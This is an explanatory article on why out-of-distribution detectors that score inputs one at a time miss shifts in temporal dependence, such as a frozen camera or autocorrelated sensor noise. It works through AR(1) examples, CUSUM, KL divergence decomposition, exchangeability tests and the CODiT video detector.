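# Why out-of-distribution detectors that score one input at a time miss shifts in a time series

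## What a detector sees when it scores one input at a time

A camera on a self-driving car can freeze and keep sending the same picture of an empty road while the car drives on. Each picture looks ordinary by itself. The fault is visible only when successive pictures are compared, so a detector that scores each picture separately will miss it.

The software in question is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector: a method that scores how unlike the training data an input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Engineers want one because a neural network produces an answer for any input at all, including inputs that resemble nothing in its training data, and the answer often comes with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits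 and got an average confidence of 91%. (It was this paper that coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).)

The purpose of an alarm depends on the machine. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses a simulated emergency brake, in which a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle from camera images. Simulated rain can make that estimate wrong enough to cause a collision. An alarm gives the car a chance to switch to a different controller or call a human before it crashes.

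### Score, threshold, alarm

The detector gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$, which is higher for stranger inputs, and raises an alarm when $s(x) > \tau$. The threshold $\tau$ has to come from normal data, since nobody can collect every abnormal input in advance. Developers usually score a set of normal examples and put $\tau$ near the top of the range. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a test suite built around a simulated moon lander, used a high percentile of the normal scores for most of its detectors and the maximum for one.

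A variant replaces the raw score with a conformal p-value: the share of held-out normal examples that score at least as strangely as the new one, with a small-sample correction. With $n$ held-out examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

$$p(x) = \frac{|\{j : s(x_j) \ge s(x)\}| + 1}{n + 1}.$$

If 3 of 99 held-out frames score at least as high as the new frame, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04, so a detector that raises an alarm below 0.05 flags it. This method is attractive because it guarantees that a normal input triggers the detector at most 5% of the time, whichever scoring function is used. The guarantee assumes that the new input and the held-out examples are independent draws from the same distribution, and neighbouring frames in one video are unlikely to meet that assumption.

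The score itself can be almost anything. Three early choices are still the ones that newer methods measure themselves against or build on.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured a classifier's confidence by the probability it assigns to its top class, and treated low confidence as a sign that the input was out-of-distribution.

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the network's internal activations $f(x)$, or features. They computed the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes, then measured the distance from $f(x)$ to the nearest class mean, $\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$.

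The third choice is reconstruction error. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, learns from normal data only, and the score is how badly it rebuilds the new input. Cai and Koutsoukos used a version of this on camera images. A known weakness, which Mittag and colleagues point out, is that a flexible enough autoencoder also rebuilds well some inputs that are unlike its training data.

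Researchers have since refined these scores a great deal. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines three signals from one image classifier, including how fragile its decision is and how consistent its output stays when the image is transformed. *BootOOD* (2025) cites benchmarks on which many scores stop improving when the out-of-distribution inputs resemble the in-distribution ones. But all of these scores are functions of a single $x$. A per-datapoint detector is one whose score for a moment depends only on the input at that moment, so on a video it scores each frame separately. This practice is common even for sequential data. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding, criticizes most time-series OOD methods for still treating each timestamp independently.

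### Single values and sequences

Suppose two machines print long rows of heads and tails. The first tosses a fair coin for every entry. The second tosses a fair coin only for the first entry, then alternates.

On both machines, each position in the row holds heads with probability one half. The two machines therefore have the same marginal distribution, which describes how the values at one moment are distributed, ignoring all other moments. They differ in their joint distribution, which describes how the values at several moments are distributed together, including their dependence. For two neighbouring positions, the fair machine prints each of the four possible pairs (heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads, tails-tails) a quarter of the time. The alternating machine prints heads-tails half the time and tails-heads half the time, and never prints the other two.

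A per-datapoint detector has access to the dependence between values within one time step, but not to dependence between steps. It reads all of a frame's many thousands of pixels at once, so it can detect an impossible combination of them. The same applies to the lander of Mittag and colleagues, which reports eight numbers at every step. One of their test faults shuffles some of those numbers across time. Each number keeps its own distribution, but the eight no longer fit together at each step, and a per-datapoint detector can in principle detect that.

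The term for shifts in that dependence, temporal OOD, comes from *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022), which is also the source of the frozen-camera example. A window, meaning a fixed number of consecutive inputs scored together, is temporal OOD if it comes from outside the training distribution but would pass for normal without its time-dependency. The test is to put the window's frames in random order. If the result looks like ordinary data, the abnormality was temporal. By this test, fog, rain and snow are not temporal shifts, because a foggy frame is still foggy after the shuffle.

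The definition is a bit loose. It does not specify who or what must mistake the shuffled window for normal data, and it fits the frozen camera poorly. Shuffling sixteen copies of one picture changes nothing, and nobody would take them for sixteen frames of normal driving, even though each looks normal on its own. It seems best to go by the property that Kaur and colleagues treat as crucial and use "temporal OOD" for a stretch of data that is abnormal as a sequence although its single inputs look normal.

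Statisticians and data miners have long had names for this. *Anomaly Detection*, a widely used survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), distinguishes three cases. A point anomaly is odd by itself, like a card payment far above anything the customer usually spends. A contextual anomaly is odd only given its surroundings, like a temperature of 35°F in summer, which would be normal in winter. A collective anomaly is a group of values that are odd together, though each may be fine alone. The survey's example is a heart recording in which an ordinary low value persists for too long, which is similar to the frozen camera's repeated image.

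Contextual anomalies are the easier of the two to handle. Adding the month to the temperature reading turns 35°F in July into a point anomaly that a per-datapoint detector can catch. A frozen frame has no comparable label unless someone first compares it with its neighbours. Chandola and colleagues also noted that most research dealt with point anomalies.

### One input, a shuffled window, an ordered window

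The frozen camera shows that "looking at the sequence" can mean two things. A detector can look at a window of inputs and ignore their order, or it can use the order too. The two coin machines show how much a detector gains by going from a single input to an unordered window, and from there to an ordered one. Suppose the fair machine is the normal one, and someone has replaced it with the alternating one.

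With one toss there is nothing to go on, since heads and tails are equally likely either way.

If the order of ten tosses is discarded, only the number of heads remains. The alternating machine gives exactly five heads every time, while the fair machine does so in 252 of 1,024 cases, or about 25%. A count of five therefore favours the alternating machine by about four to one, which is weak evidence, though it would add up over many windows. But most detectors raise an alarm on unusual values, and five is the fair machine's most common count, so they would rate the alternating machine's output as highly normal.

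Seeing the ten tosses in order is nearly enough to tell which machine produced them. Strict alternation occurs in 2 of 1,024 windows from the fair machine and in every window from the other, so a window that alternates strictly gives odds of 512 to one in favor of the other machine.

An unordered window statistic is computed from a window of inputs and stays the same when those inputs are reordered. Detectors mix these with statistics that depend on order. One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* summarises a rolling window with a list of descriptive statistics. The candidates for that list include means, variances and ranges, which are unordered, and slopes and autocorrelations (correlations of a series with its own earlier values), which depend on order. An unordered statistic is enough to detect the frozen camera, because the number of distinct frames in the window is one.

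It is also possible to use a window and gain very little from it. Cai and Koutsoukos found that an alarm on a single p-value goes off too often to be practical, so they pool many p-values into one number, built from the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \epsilon\, p_i^{\,\epsilon-1}$$

for values of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. It grows when many of the p-values are small. This is a sensible way to suppress false alarms, but a product is the same in any order. Worse, by the time the pooling starts, each frame has shrunk to a single number for how strange it looks by itself. A run of identical, ordinary frames produces a run of identical, ordinary p-values, and the product stays low unless the camera happens to have frozen on a mildly odd frame.

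### Reading the numbers

Three measures recur in the literature, and the following example illustrates them. A detector gives five normal readings scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Then a fault starts, and the next five readings score 3.5, 5, 6, 8 and 9, in that order.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random abnormal example scores higher than a random normal one. For example, five abnormal and five normal scores make 25 pairs. If the abnormal score is higher in 21 of them, the AUROC is 21/25, or 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score normal inputs as more abnormal than the abnormal ones.

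Unlike AUROC, an alarm requires a threshold. At a threshold of 4.5, one of the five normal readings triggers an alarm, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. The second faulty reading is the first to exceed the threshold, so the detection delay, the time from the start of the shift to the first alarm, is one step. Raising the threshold to 7.5 eliminates the false alarms but increases the delay to three steps, a tradeoff that every detector has in some form.

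If the same five faulty scores arrive in reverse order, starting with 9, the delay drops to zero at either threshold and the AUROC is still 0.84. AUROC doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so it can't show how quickly a detector reacts. Delay alone is also misleading, because a detector that raises alarms too often will always react quickly. For example, one that goes off on every fifth reading, whatever the input, will "detect" any fault within five steps.

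Papers report results differently, which matters when comparing their figures. Kaur and colleagues measure delay in windows. Mittag and colleagues measure it in time steps and record the last step of the run when no alarm sounds, so a missed fault appears as a long delay. Lee and colleagues, like Kaur and colleagues, treat normal data as the "positive" class, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of abnormal inputs a detector catches when it wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs. On one pair of photo collections, Lee and colleagues raised that share from 45.6% to 90.9%.

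A detector can have a good AUROC even if its scores are badly off as probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel showed photographs of scenes to a classifier trained on small pictures of animals and vehicles, its average confidence was still 72%, yet ranking by confidence separated familiar from unfamiliar pictures with an AUROC of 0.95. A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is a poor guide when one class is much rarer than the other, as faults are. On a camera that takes 30 frames a second, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame raises about 18 false alarms a minute.

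### The other meaning of "temporal"

Some recent papers use "temporal" in a different sense, to describe data that change over months or years. In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe a perception system that learned one year's traffic patterns and gets worse as roads, seasons and driving habits change. During training, they penalize swings in the classifier's confidence from one period to the next. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) uses "temporal out-of-distribution detection" in its title for the same slow drift. The method updates its estimate of what each class normally looks like at every timestep, where a timestep is a whole batch of data from one period.

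Slow drift is a real but different problem, because it changes the marginal distribution. Individual street scenes from this year look different from last year's. Within a timestep, T-QPM scores each image-caption pair on its own against a fixed threshold, so shuffling the pairs in that timestep leaves every score the same.

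## Two series with identical single values

Slow drift gives a per-datapoint detector some signal, but other shifts give it none. The simplest example uses one sensor, and every number in it can be calculated with a little algebra.

Suppose a healthy sensor returns independent draws from $N(0,1)$, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then it develops a fault, and its readings start to follow

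$$x_t = \phi\, x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\phi^2}\;\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is a fresh draw from $N(0,1)$ and $\phi$ is a fixed number between $-1$ and $1$. Each faulty reading is part previous reading and part new noise. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), and $\phi$ is its autocorrelation from one step to the next. At $\phi = 0$ there is no fault. At $\phi = 0.95$ the readings wander slowly: a reading of 2 leads to something near 1.9, give or take 0.3.

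The square root keeps the variance constant. If $x_{t-1}$ has variance 1, then $x_t$ has variance $\phi^2 + (1-\phi^2) = 1$. A sum of independent normal variables is normal, so $x_t$ and every later reading also follow $N(0,1)$. A single faulty reading therefore has the same distribution as a single healthy one.

### Why no score of a single reading helps

For any score $s(x)$ and threshold $\tau$, the probability that $s(x) > \tau$ depends only on the distribution of $x$, which is the same for both sensors, so the detector raises alarms equally often on both. The AUROC, which counts ties as half, is 0.5 because a faulty reading and a healthy one are independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to score higher.

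The argument holds for any $s$, including reconstruction error, classifier confidence, distance to a class mean, and the output of a network trained on thousands of labelled examples of this fault. It requires only that the marginal distributions match, not that the healthy readings are independent, so it also applies to two videos whose individual frames have the same distribution.

The fault changes the pattern of alarms. A detector that goes off when a reading is more than 2.58 from zero does so for 1% of healthy readings. At $\phi = 0.95$, a faulty reading of 2.6 sets it off, and the next reading has more than a one-in-three chance of doing the same. Since the overall rate is still 1%, the alarms come in bunches with long gaps between them. The first alarm after the fault therefore tends to come later than the first false alarm would on the healthy sensor.

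### How much evidence the order contains

After a reading of 1.2, the faulty sensor at $\phi = 0.95$ will probably return something close to 1.14. The healthy sensor could return anything. To turn this into a measure of evidence, divide the probability density of the new reading under the fault by its density on the healthy sensor, and take the logarithm:

$$\ell_t = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^2) \;-\; \frac{(x_t-\phi x_{t-1})^2}{2(1-\phi^2)} \;+\; \frac{x_t^2}{2}.$$

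If the next reading is 1.1, then $\ell_t$ is 1.76, or odds of about 6 to 1 in favour of the fault. If it is $-0.5$, then $\ell_t$ is $-12.5$, or odds of about 270,000 to 1 in favour of a healthy sensor, because a faulty sensor almost never jumps that far.

On the faulty sensor, $(x_t-\phi x_{t-1})^2$ averages $1-\phi^2$ and $x_t^2$ averages 1. The last two terms then average $-\frac12$ and $+\frac12$ and cancel, which leaves

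$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_t] = -\tfrac12\ln(1-\phi^2).$$

This average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence per step, the standard measure of how fast evidence for one distribution over another builds up. It is measured here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. At $\phi = 0.95$ it is 1.16 nats, so a typical step multiplies the odds of a fault by about 3.2. At $\phi = 0.5$ it is 0.14 nats, which multiplies the odds by only 1.15.

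The delay follows from a rule that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. It keeps a running total that can't fall below zero,

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ passes a threshold. Without the reset at zero, a long healthy period would build up a deficit that the fault would first have to make good. On the healthy sensor $\ell_t$ averages $-8.1$ at $\phi = 0.95$ and $-0.19$ at $\phi = 0.5$, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the fault it climbs.

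A threshold of $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ limits false alarms to at most one per 1,000 steps on average. The total reaches it in about 6 steps at 1.16 nats per step, and in about 48 steps at 0.14 nats. These counts are approximate because the total usually jumps a little past the threshold and may not start from exactly zero. No other method can do much better. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) recall in *Testing exchangeability* the classical result for a simpler problem, in which a fault is either present from the start or never occurs. In that case, adding up log-likelihood ratios gives the shortest expected wait, apart from the overshoot. Much the same holds for a fault that begins midway.

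The ideal test assumes that the engineer chose the right $\phi$ in advance. If the test is tuned for $\phi = 0.95$ and the fault has $\phi = 0.5$, the total drifts down by 3.2 nats per step, and the test will almost never catch the fault. The opposite mistake does much less harm, because a test tuned for $\phi = 0.5$ still gains 0.44 nats per step on a fault with $\phi = 0.95$ and catches it in about 16 steps.

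### Splitting a shift into two parts

There is a general formula behind this example. Suppose healthy readings are independent draws from a distribution $Q$, and $k$ shifted readings have the joint distribution $P$, with marginal distributions $P_1, \dots, P_k$. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q^{k}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}(P_i \,\|\, Q) \;+\; C(P).$$

The sum measures how far the single readings have moved. The total correlation, $C(P)$, is the divergence between $P$ and the distribution with the same marginals but independent readings. The formula follows from multiplying and dividing the likelihood ratio by the product of $P$'s marginals, which separates the logarithm into the two parts. *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Cook, 2025) proves the formula for variables with finitely many values, and the same algebra works with densities.

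A per-datapoint detector can use only the sum of marginal divergences. For the faulty sensor, that sum is zero and the total correlation is $-\frac{k-1}{2}\ln(1-\phi^2)$. The factor is $k-1$ because the first reading has no predecessor. Ten readings at $\phi = 0.95$ therefore contain 10.5 nats of evidence that a per-datapoint detector cannot use.

Cook's own test cases are draws from a small urn without replacement. With two balls in each of three colours, each draw has a one-third chance of being any given colour, just as independent draws would. Three draws together still diverge from independence by 0.248 bits (the same quantity with base-2 logarithms). Pairs of draws account for 0.189 bits, and the other 0.059 appear only when all three draws are considered together.

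A detector that compares each input with only one other can still miss a shift. If a third coin toss comes up heads exactly when the first two match, every pair of tosses looks fair and independent, and the dependence shows only when all three are examined together.

The formula requires healthy readings to be independent, but in a video or a recording of someone walking, each reading depends on earlier ones. In such cases, the evidence at each step comes from the difference between how the next input depends on past inputs under the fault and how it depends on them normally.

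### Adding up single scores

CUSUM, which adds up the scores over time, seems an obvious fix for a detector that considers one input at a time. Quality-control engineers adopted it for a similar reason. *SPC slides 7*, lecture slides from the University of the Aegean, explains that the older Shewhart chart uses only the current observation, so it misses small shifts that persist.

Adding up scores over time works well when the average score changes. Suppose a different fault raises the variance of the readings from 1 to 1.5, and the score is the squared reading. A single score barely separates faulty readings from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.56. But the average score rises from 1 to 1.5, so the running total of each score's excess over the normal mean grows by about 0.5 per step and eventually passes any threshold.

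On the autocorrelated sensor, the squared reading averages 1 both before and after the fault. The average of any other score of a single reading also stays the same, because it depends only on the marginal distribution, which the fault doesn't change. The scores therefore lack the upward drift that CUSUM was designed to detect.

The total does swing more widely after the shift, because high scores now follow high scores. Over a long stretch, the variance of a sum of squared readings is $(1+\phi^2)/(1-\phi^2)$ times its healthy value, which is 19.5 times at $\phi = 0.95$ but only 1.7 times at $\phi = 0.5$. With a high threshold, the wider swings can cause an alarm sooner than on the healthy sensor. However, the total detects the shift only through this side effect, and more slowly than a test that uses the pairs directly.

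Computing the autocorrelation of the same scores works better. Neighbouring squared readings have a correlation of $\phi^2$, which is 0.90 at $\phi = 0.95$ and 0.25 at $\phi = 0.5$, compared with zero on the healthy sensor. An engineer who has only a log of old anomaly scores can therefore still find this fault.

Squaring discards information. An autocorrelation estimated from $n$ independent readings has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. The raw readings have a correlation of 0.5, which is three standard errors from zero with 36 readings, but the squared readings have a correlation of 0.25 and need 144 to reach the same threshold. Some scores discard all the information. For example, if a detector gives heads and tails the same score, its output on the alternating coin machine is constant.

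### Averaging a window

The mean of ten readings is an unordered window statistic, so it might seem as blind as the single scores. It isn't. Ten independent readings partly cancel, which gives their mean a variance of 0.10. Faulty readings tend to lie on the same side of zero and cancel less. For a window of $n$ readings,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\,n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\,\phi^k\Big],$$

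and at $n = 10$ and $\phi = 0.95$ this comes to 0.85. Let the score be the distance of the window mean from zero. For two normal variables centred on zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ (faulty) and $\sigma_0$ (healthy), the AUROC of that score is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(\sigma_1/\sigma_0)$. The ratio here is 2.9, so the AUROC is 0.79. At $\phi = 0.5$ the variance is 0.26 and the AUROC 0.65.

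The spread of the readings within a window is an even better clue. A reading's variance of 1 is the variance of the window mean plus the average variance within the window. On the healthy sensor that is 0.10 plus 0.90, and at $\phi = 0.95$ it is 0.85 plus 0.15. A faulty window stands out mostly because its ten readings are too much alike, so a detector will only catch it if it raises alarms on unusually small spreads as well as large ones.

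This helps to explain a result in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025). Its detector computes just two numbers per window for each sensor, yet it matched or beat detectors with far more elaborate features, including one that uses 794. The first number is the window mean, and the second is a similarity measure based on the squared differences between the last reading and all the others. For ten readings, those squared differences add up to 18 on average on the healthy sensor and 3.9 on the faulty one at $\phi = 0.95$.

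Scoring the window mean can also fail. At $\phi = -0.95$, the readings change sign at nearly every step and almost cancel, so the variance of the mean falls to about 0.005. A detector that treats large means as anomalous then does far worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.13.

Some shifts also can't be detected by any unordered statistic. Sorting ten independent draws from $N(0,1)$ into ascending order leaves every unordered statistic unchanged, yet independent draws arrive in that order in only one of every 3,628,800 windows on average.

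### Predicting the next reading

Many detectors for robots and other controlled machines use a model that forecasts the next input from the current input and action. They raise an alarm when the one-step prediction error, the difference between the forecast and the actual next input, is large. These detectors use two consecutive inputs, which should be enough to reveal the dependence between neighbours.

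But the model learned to forecast from healthy data, where the previous reading doesn't help predict the next one. The best forecast there is always zero, so the prediction error equals the reading itself, which follows $N(0,1)$ before and after the fault. A detector that scores each error separately therefore still has an AUROC of 0.5.

The same thing can happen with a machine with real dynamics. Suppose its next state equals the model's forecast plus a random disturbance, such as a gust of wind, so that the prediction error is the disturbance. If gusts of the usual strength start to come in long runs from one direction, the sequence of errors becomes unusual even though each error is as ordinary as before.

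If the noise is in the sensor instead, the errors can even shrink. Suppose a state hardly changes from step to step but ranges widely over time, and the sensor adds noise of variance 1. The best forecast is roughly the current reading, so the error is roughly the difference between two successive noise values. The variance of that error is 2 for independent noise and 0.1 for noise with $\phi = 0.95$. A detector that looks for large errors would therefore score the faulty sensor as more normal than a working one.

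*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) predicted that one-step errors would not reveal such noise, and its experiments largely confirmed this. The fix is to treat the errors as a new series and test whether each error helps predict the next.

### Tests of exchangeability

Each of these remedies targets a particular kind of dependence. Statisticians also ask more generally whether the order of the data matters. A sequence is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the faulty sensor's readings aren't, because shuffling them breaks up the slow wandering.

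*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a way to test whether a stream is exchangeable while the data arrive. The method scores how strange each new reading looks compared with all the readings so far, then ranks that score among theirs to get a conformal p-value, breaking ties at random. If the stream is exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a gambler bets that the stream isn't exchangeable. Before each step she chooses a betting function $f$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with an average value of 1, and when the p-value $p$ arrives, her capital is multiplied by $f(p)$. For example, $f(p) = 1.5 - p$ increases her capital when the p-value is below 0.5. Because $f$ averages 1, the game is fair as long as the stream is exchangeable, and the chance that a starting capital of 1 ever reaches 1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000. A large gain is therefore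 evidence that the stream isn't exchangeable. Her capital over time is called a conformal test martingale, where a martingale is the mathematical model of a fair game.

Vovk's running example is a set of handwritten digits collected by the US Postal Service. A standard batch test on the strangeness scores gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-11}$ with ordinary distances between images and $7.5\times10^{-16}$ with a more sophisticated distance, so the digits are clearly not in random order. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses the same kind of bet to detect change points and help decide when a deployed model needs retraining.

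With the faulty sensor, a gambler who ranks readings by their distance from zero and places the same bet every time doesn't make money, because her individual p-values are still spread almost evenly in the long run. She has to bet on runs. An algorithm called the Simple Jumper does this by dividing the capital among three strategies, one that bets on small p-values, one that bets on large ones and one that abstains. At each step it moves a little money between them. During a run of small p-values, most of the capital ends up with the strategy that bets on them.

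The gambler sees only p-values because seeing the readings themselves could keep her from winning. Ramdas and colleagues proved that, for coin tosses, she can't win if she bets on each toss knowing all the earlier ones. Her bet has to be fair whatever the coin's bias, because a biased coin is exchangeable too. Suppose each dollar becomes $a$ dollars on heads and $b$ on tails. Fairness requires $a \le 1$ for a coin that nearly always lands heads and $b \le 1$ for one that nearly always lands tails, so she never gains on any toss. *Betting on Moments* (2026), which develops a new family of these bets, still relies on p-values for this reason.

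Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, avoid the problem by showing the gambler the next two readings without their order and letting her bet on which came first. If the readings are exchangeable, each order has probability one half. Suppose the last reading was 1.2 and the next two are 1.1 and $-0.5$. If the sensor is faulty with $\phi = 0.5$, the chance that 1.1 came first is about 75%. The best bet multiplies her capital by 1.51 if 1.1 came first and by 0.49 otherwise.

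She doesn't need to know $\phi$ in advance, because she can estimate it from earlier readings. Saha and Ramdas proved that her capital grows exponentially against this kind of series unless $\phi$ is zero. But she can stop only after a complete pair.

Ramdas and colleagues test coin tosses differently. They calculate the likelihood of the data under a Markov chain, in which each toss depends on the one before, and average it over all possible strengths of that dependence. They then divide this average by the likelihood under independent tosses of whichever single coin fits best. The test detects dependence between neighbouring tosses, but it can also detect a change in the chance of heads. In one simulation, the tosses were all independent, but the chance of heads rose from 0.1 to 0.4 halfway through 10,000 tosses. By the end, the equivalent p-value was below $10^{-20}$. An engineer therefore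 can't tell from an alarm alone whether the marginal distribution or the dependence changed.

No test detects every departure from exchangeability. If only the first toss comes from a different coin, there will never be enough data to show it. The designer of a test therefore has to choose which kinds of dependence to look for.

A bigger difficulty for OOD detection is that time series are rarely exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. Saha and Ramdas applied their test to hourly measurements of six air pollutants at one station in Beijing, and it rejected exchangeability for all six. As far as anyone knows, the sensors were working properly, and the test rejected exchangeability because pollution at noon resembles pollution at eleven. To be useful as a fault alarm, the test needs a stream that is exchangeable when there is no fault. The errors of a good forecasting model may come close,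 but this approach can fail too. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the assumption of exchangeable scores for systems that keep learning after deployment and produce the same scores that the test monitors.

These tests also compare a stream with its own past, not with training data. A sensor that was faulty from the start would therefore pass if its readings were independent draws from the wrong distribution.

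### Where the argument stops

The proof covers any detector that scores one input at a time, but the engineer chooses what counts as one input. A velocity reading or a motion-blurred photograph contains some information about the recent past, so a per-datapoint detector may catch a shift that would be invisible in positions or sharp images. The engineer can also treat each pair of neighbouring readings as one input. That would solve the problem for the faulty sensor above, but not for one that follows $x_t = \phi x_{t-2} + \sqrt{1-\phi^2}\,\varepsilon_t$, where each reading depends on the one two steps back. Neighbouring readings are then independent, each neighbouring pair has the same distribution as in a healthy sensor, and a detector that scores those pairs one at a time has an AUROC of 0.5. Longer windows can reveal this fault, but they still miss shifts that appear only across more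 readings than the window holds.

The proof also requires the marginal distributions to match exactly, and real faults rarely produce an exact match. Without the square root in the faulty sensor's formula, the readings at $\phi = 0.95$ would eventually have a standard deviation of 3.2, and distance from zero would separate them from healthy readings with an AUROC of 0.81. More often the marginal distribution changes only slightly. If the fault also raises the variance by 10%, for example, the AUROC of a single reading rises from 0.5 to about 0.515, and the marginal distribution contributes 0.0023 nats per step. CUSUM can accumulate this evidence because the average of the squared readings has changed, but even an ideal test of the single values would need around 2,900 steps to detect the fault. A test that uses the dependence between readings would still need only about 6.

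## A frozen camera and a skidding car

Real faults rarely leave the marginal distribution exactly as it was, but a test designer can come close by copying normal data. Kaur and colleagues did this for the frozen camera. They took 27 drives in clear daytime weather from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, picked a random moment in each, and replaced every later frame with the frame from that moment. Every picture in this "replay" dataset comes from a normal drive, so a per-datapoint detector has almost nothing to go on. (It has a little, because a freeze early in a drive lasts longer than one near the end, so pictures from the starts of drives turn up too often.)

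Kaur and colleagues also used recordings of real cars, from a collection that Noor and colleagues published in 2020 for recognising aggressive driving. The car drifts in 100 of the clips, skidding on slippery ground or after the driver loses control, and drives straight in another 72. They argue that nobody can recognise a drift from one frame, because a drift is defined by how the car's position changes between frames.

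In both tests, the detectors classified windows of 16 consecutive frames. For the simulator, Kaur and colleagues trained on 20 other normal drives and held out 13 more to compute conformal p-values. For the real cars, they split the 72 normal clips into 24 for training, 14 for p-values and 34 for testing.

### The rival detectors

Two of the detectors in the comparison score one frame at a time. Both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes a picture as a probability distribution over short lists of numbers rather than as one list. Training pulls these distributions towards a standard bell curve.

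Cai and Koutsoukos's detector draws several encodings of each frame, rebuilds the frame from each encoding, and turns each reconstruction error into a p-value. The slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* explain that the repeated draws expose the decoder, the half of the network that rebuilds frames, to variations of the input. The detector then pools the p-values for each frame and runs a CUSUM (cumulative sum) test over the frames.

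Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021) score each frame by the KL divergence between its encoding and the bell curve, without rebuilding the picture. They use a β-VAE, a variant whose training pulls encodings harder towards the bell curve, which encourages each number in the encoding to capture a separate feature of the picture. They also pool p-values over the frames of a window.

The third competing method uses the sequence. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021), in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*, start from optical flow, an estimate of how far and in which direction each part of the picture has moved since the last frame. They train a VAE on the flow in normal videos and score a new window by how far its encoding lies from the bell curve. A frozen camera produces no flow, and a skidding car produces flow in unusual directions.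 The method works only on video and has no guarantee on false alarms.

### How CODiT scores a window

CODiT, the detector that Kaur and colleagues propose, relies on a network trained to identify which of five transformations a window of video has undergone. The training uses only normal windows. Before the network receives each one, the training program doubles its speed by skipping every second frame, shuffles the frames, reverses them, reverses only the second half, or leaves them unchanged.

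To score a new window, CODiT goes through these steps:

1. It picks one of the five transformations at random and applies it.
2. The network assigns a probability to each of the five options.
3. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right option. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. A network that spreads its bets evenly always scores $\ln 5$, or 1.61.
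4. CODiT compares this score with the scores of held-out normal windows and gets a conformal p-value. It uses only one window from each held-out drive, since windows from the same drive are not independent.
5. It repeats all this with new random transformations, 20 times in the driving tests, and combines the 20 p-values into one number. If that number is below the chosen false-alarm rate, it raises an alarm.

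The method assumes that a network trained on normal driving will recognise a reversed or shuffled clip of normal driving, and will do worse on clips of anything else. This held on the real cars, where the network's errors were much higher on drifting windows than on normal ones under all five transformations. But a network that generalised well enough would recognise a reversed skid as easily as a reversed lane change, and the score would then be useless. Autoencoders have the same weakness when they rebuild unfamiliar pictures too well.

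The combination in step 5 follows a rule of the statistician R. A. Fisher. Multiplying $n$ p-values gives a small number even when nothing is wrong, so Fisher's method computes how often a product of $n$ independent p-values would be as small as the observed product $t$:

$$F = t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

For example, two p-values of 0.1 have a product of 0.01 and combine to $F = 0.056$. If the p-values are independent and uniform, $F$ is uniform too, so an alarm that goes off when $F$ is below 0.05 will flag 5% of normal windows.

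Using more transformations improved detection. With five p-values per window, the AUROC on the drifting cars rose from 84.78 for the weakest set of three transformations to 90.78 for all five (Kaur and colleagues give AUROC as a percentage, so guessing is 50). Shuffling seems to have been the least useful transformation, since the best set of three (87.67) and the best set of four (89.56) both left it out. A plausible reason is that a shuffled video jumps about whether or not the car is skidding, so the network recognises the shuffle either way. These differences are small, though, and each rests on a single figure.

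Using more p-values also helped, but it took more computing time. One pass through the network took about 0.003 seconds, so 20 passes run one after another take about 0.06 seconds, which is longer than the 0.033 seconds between frames at 30 frames a second.

### What the detectors scored

Both autoencoder detectors did poorly on the frozen camera. The optical-flow detector could detect the freeze, but CODiT had a higher AUROC and caught a larger share of the abnormal windows. (The paper calls this share the "true negative rate" because it counts normal windows as positives.) CODiT also beat optical flow on the drifting cars, and windows of 18 and 20 frames gave similar results.

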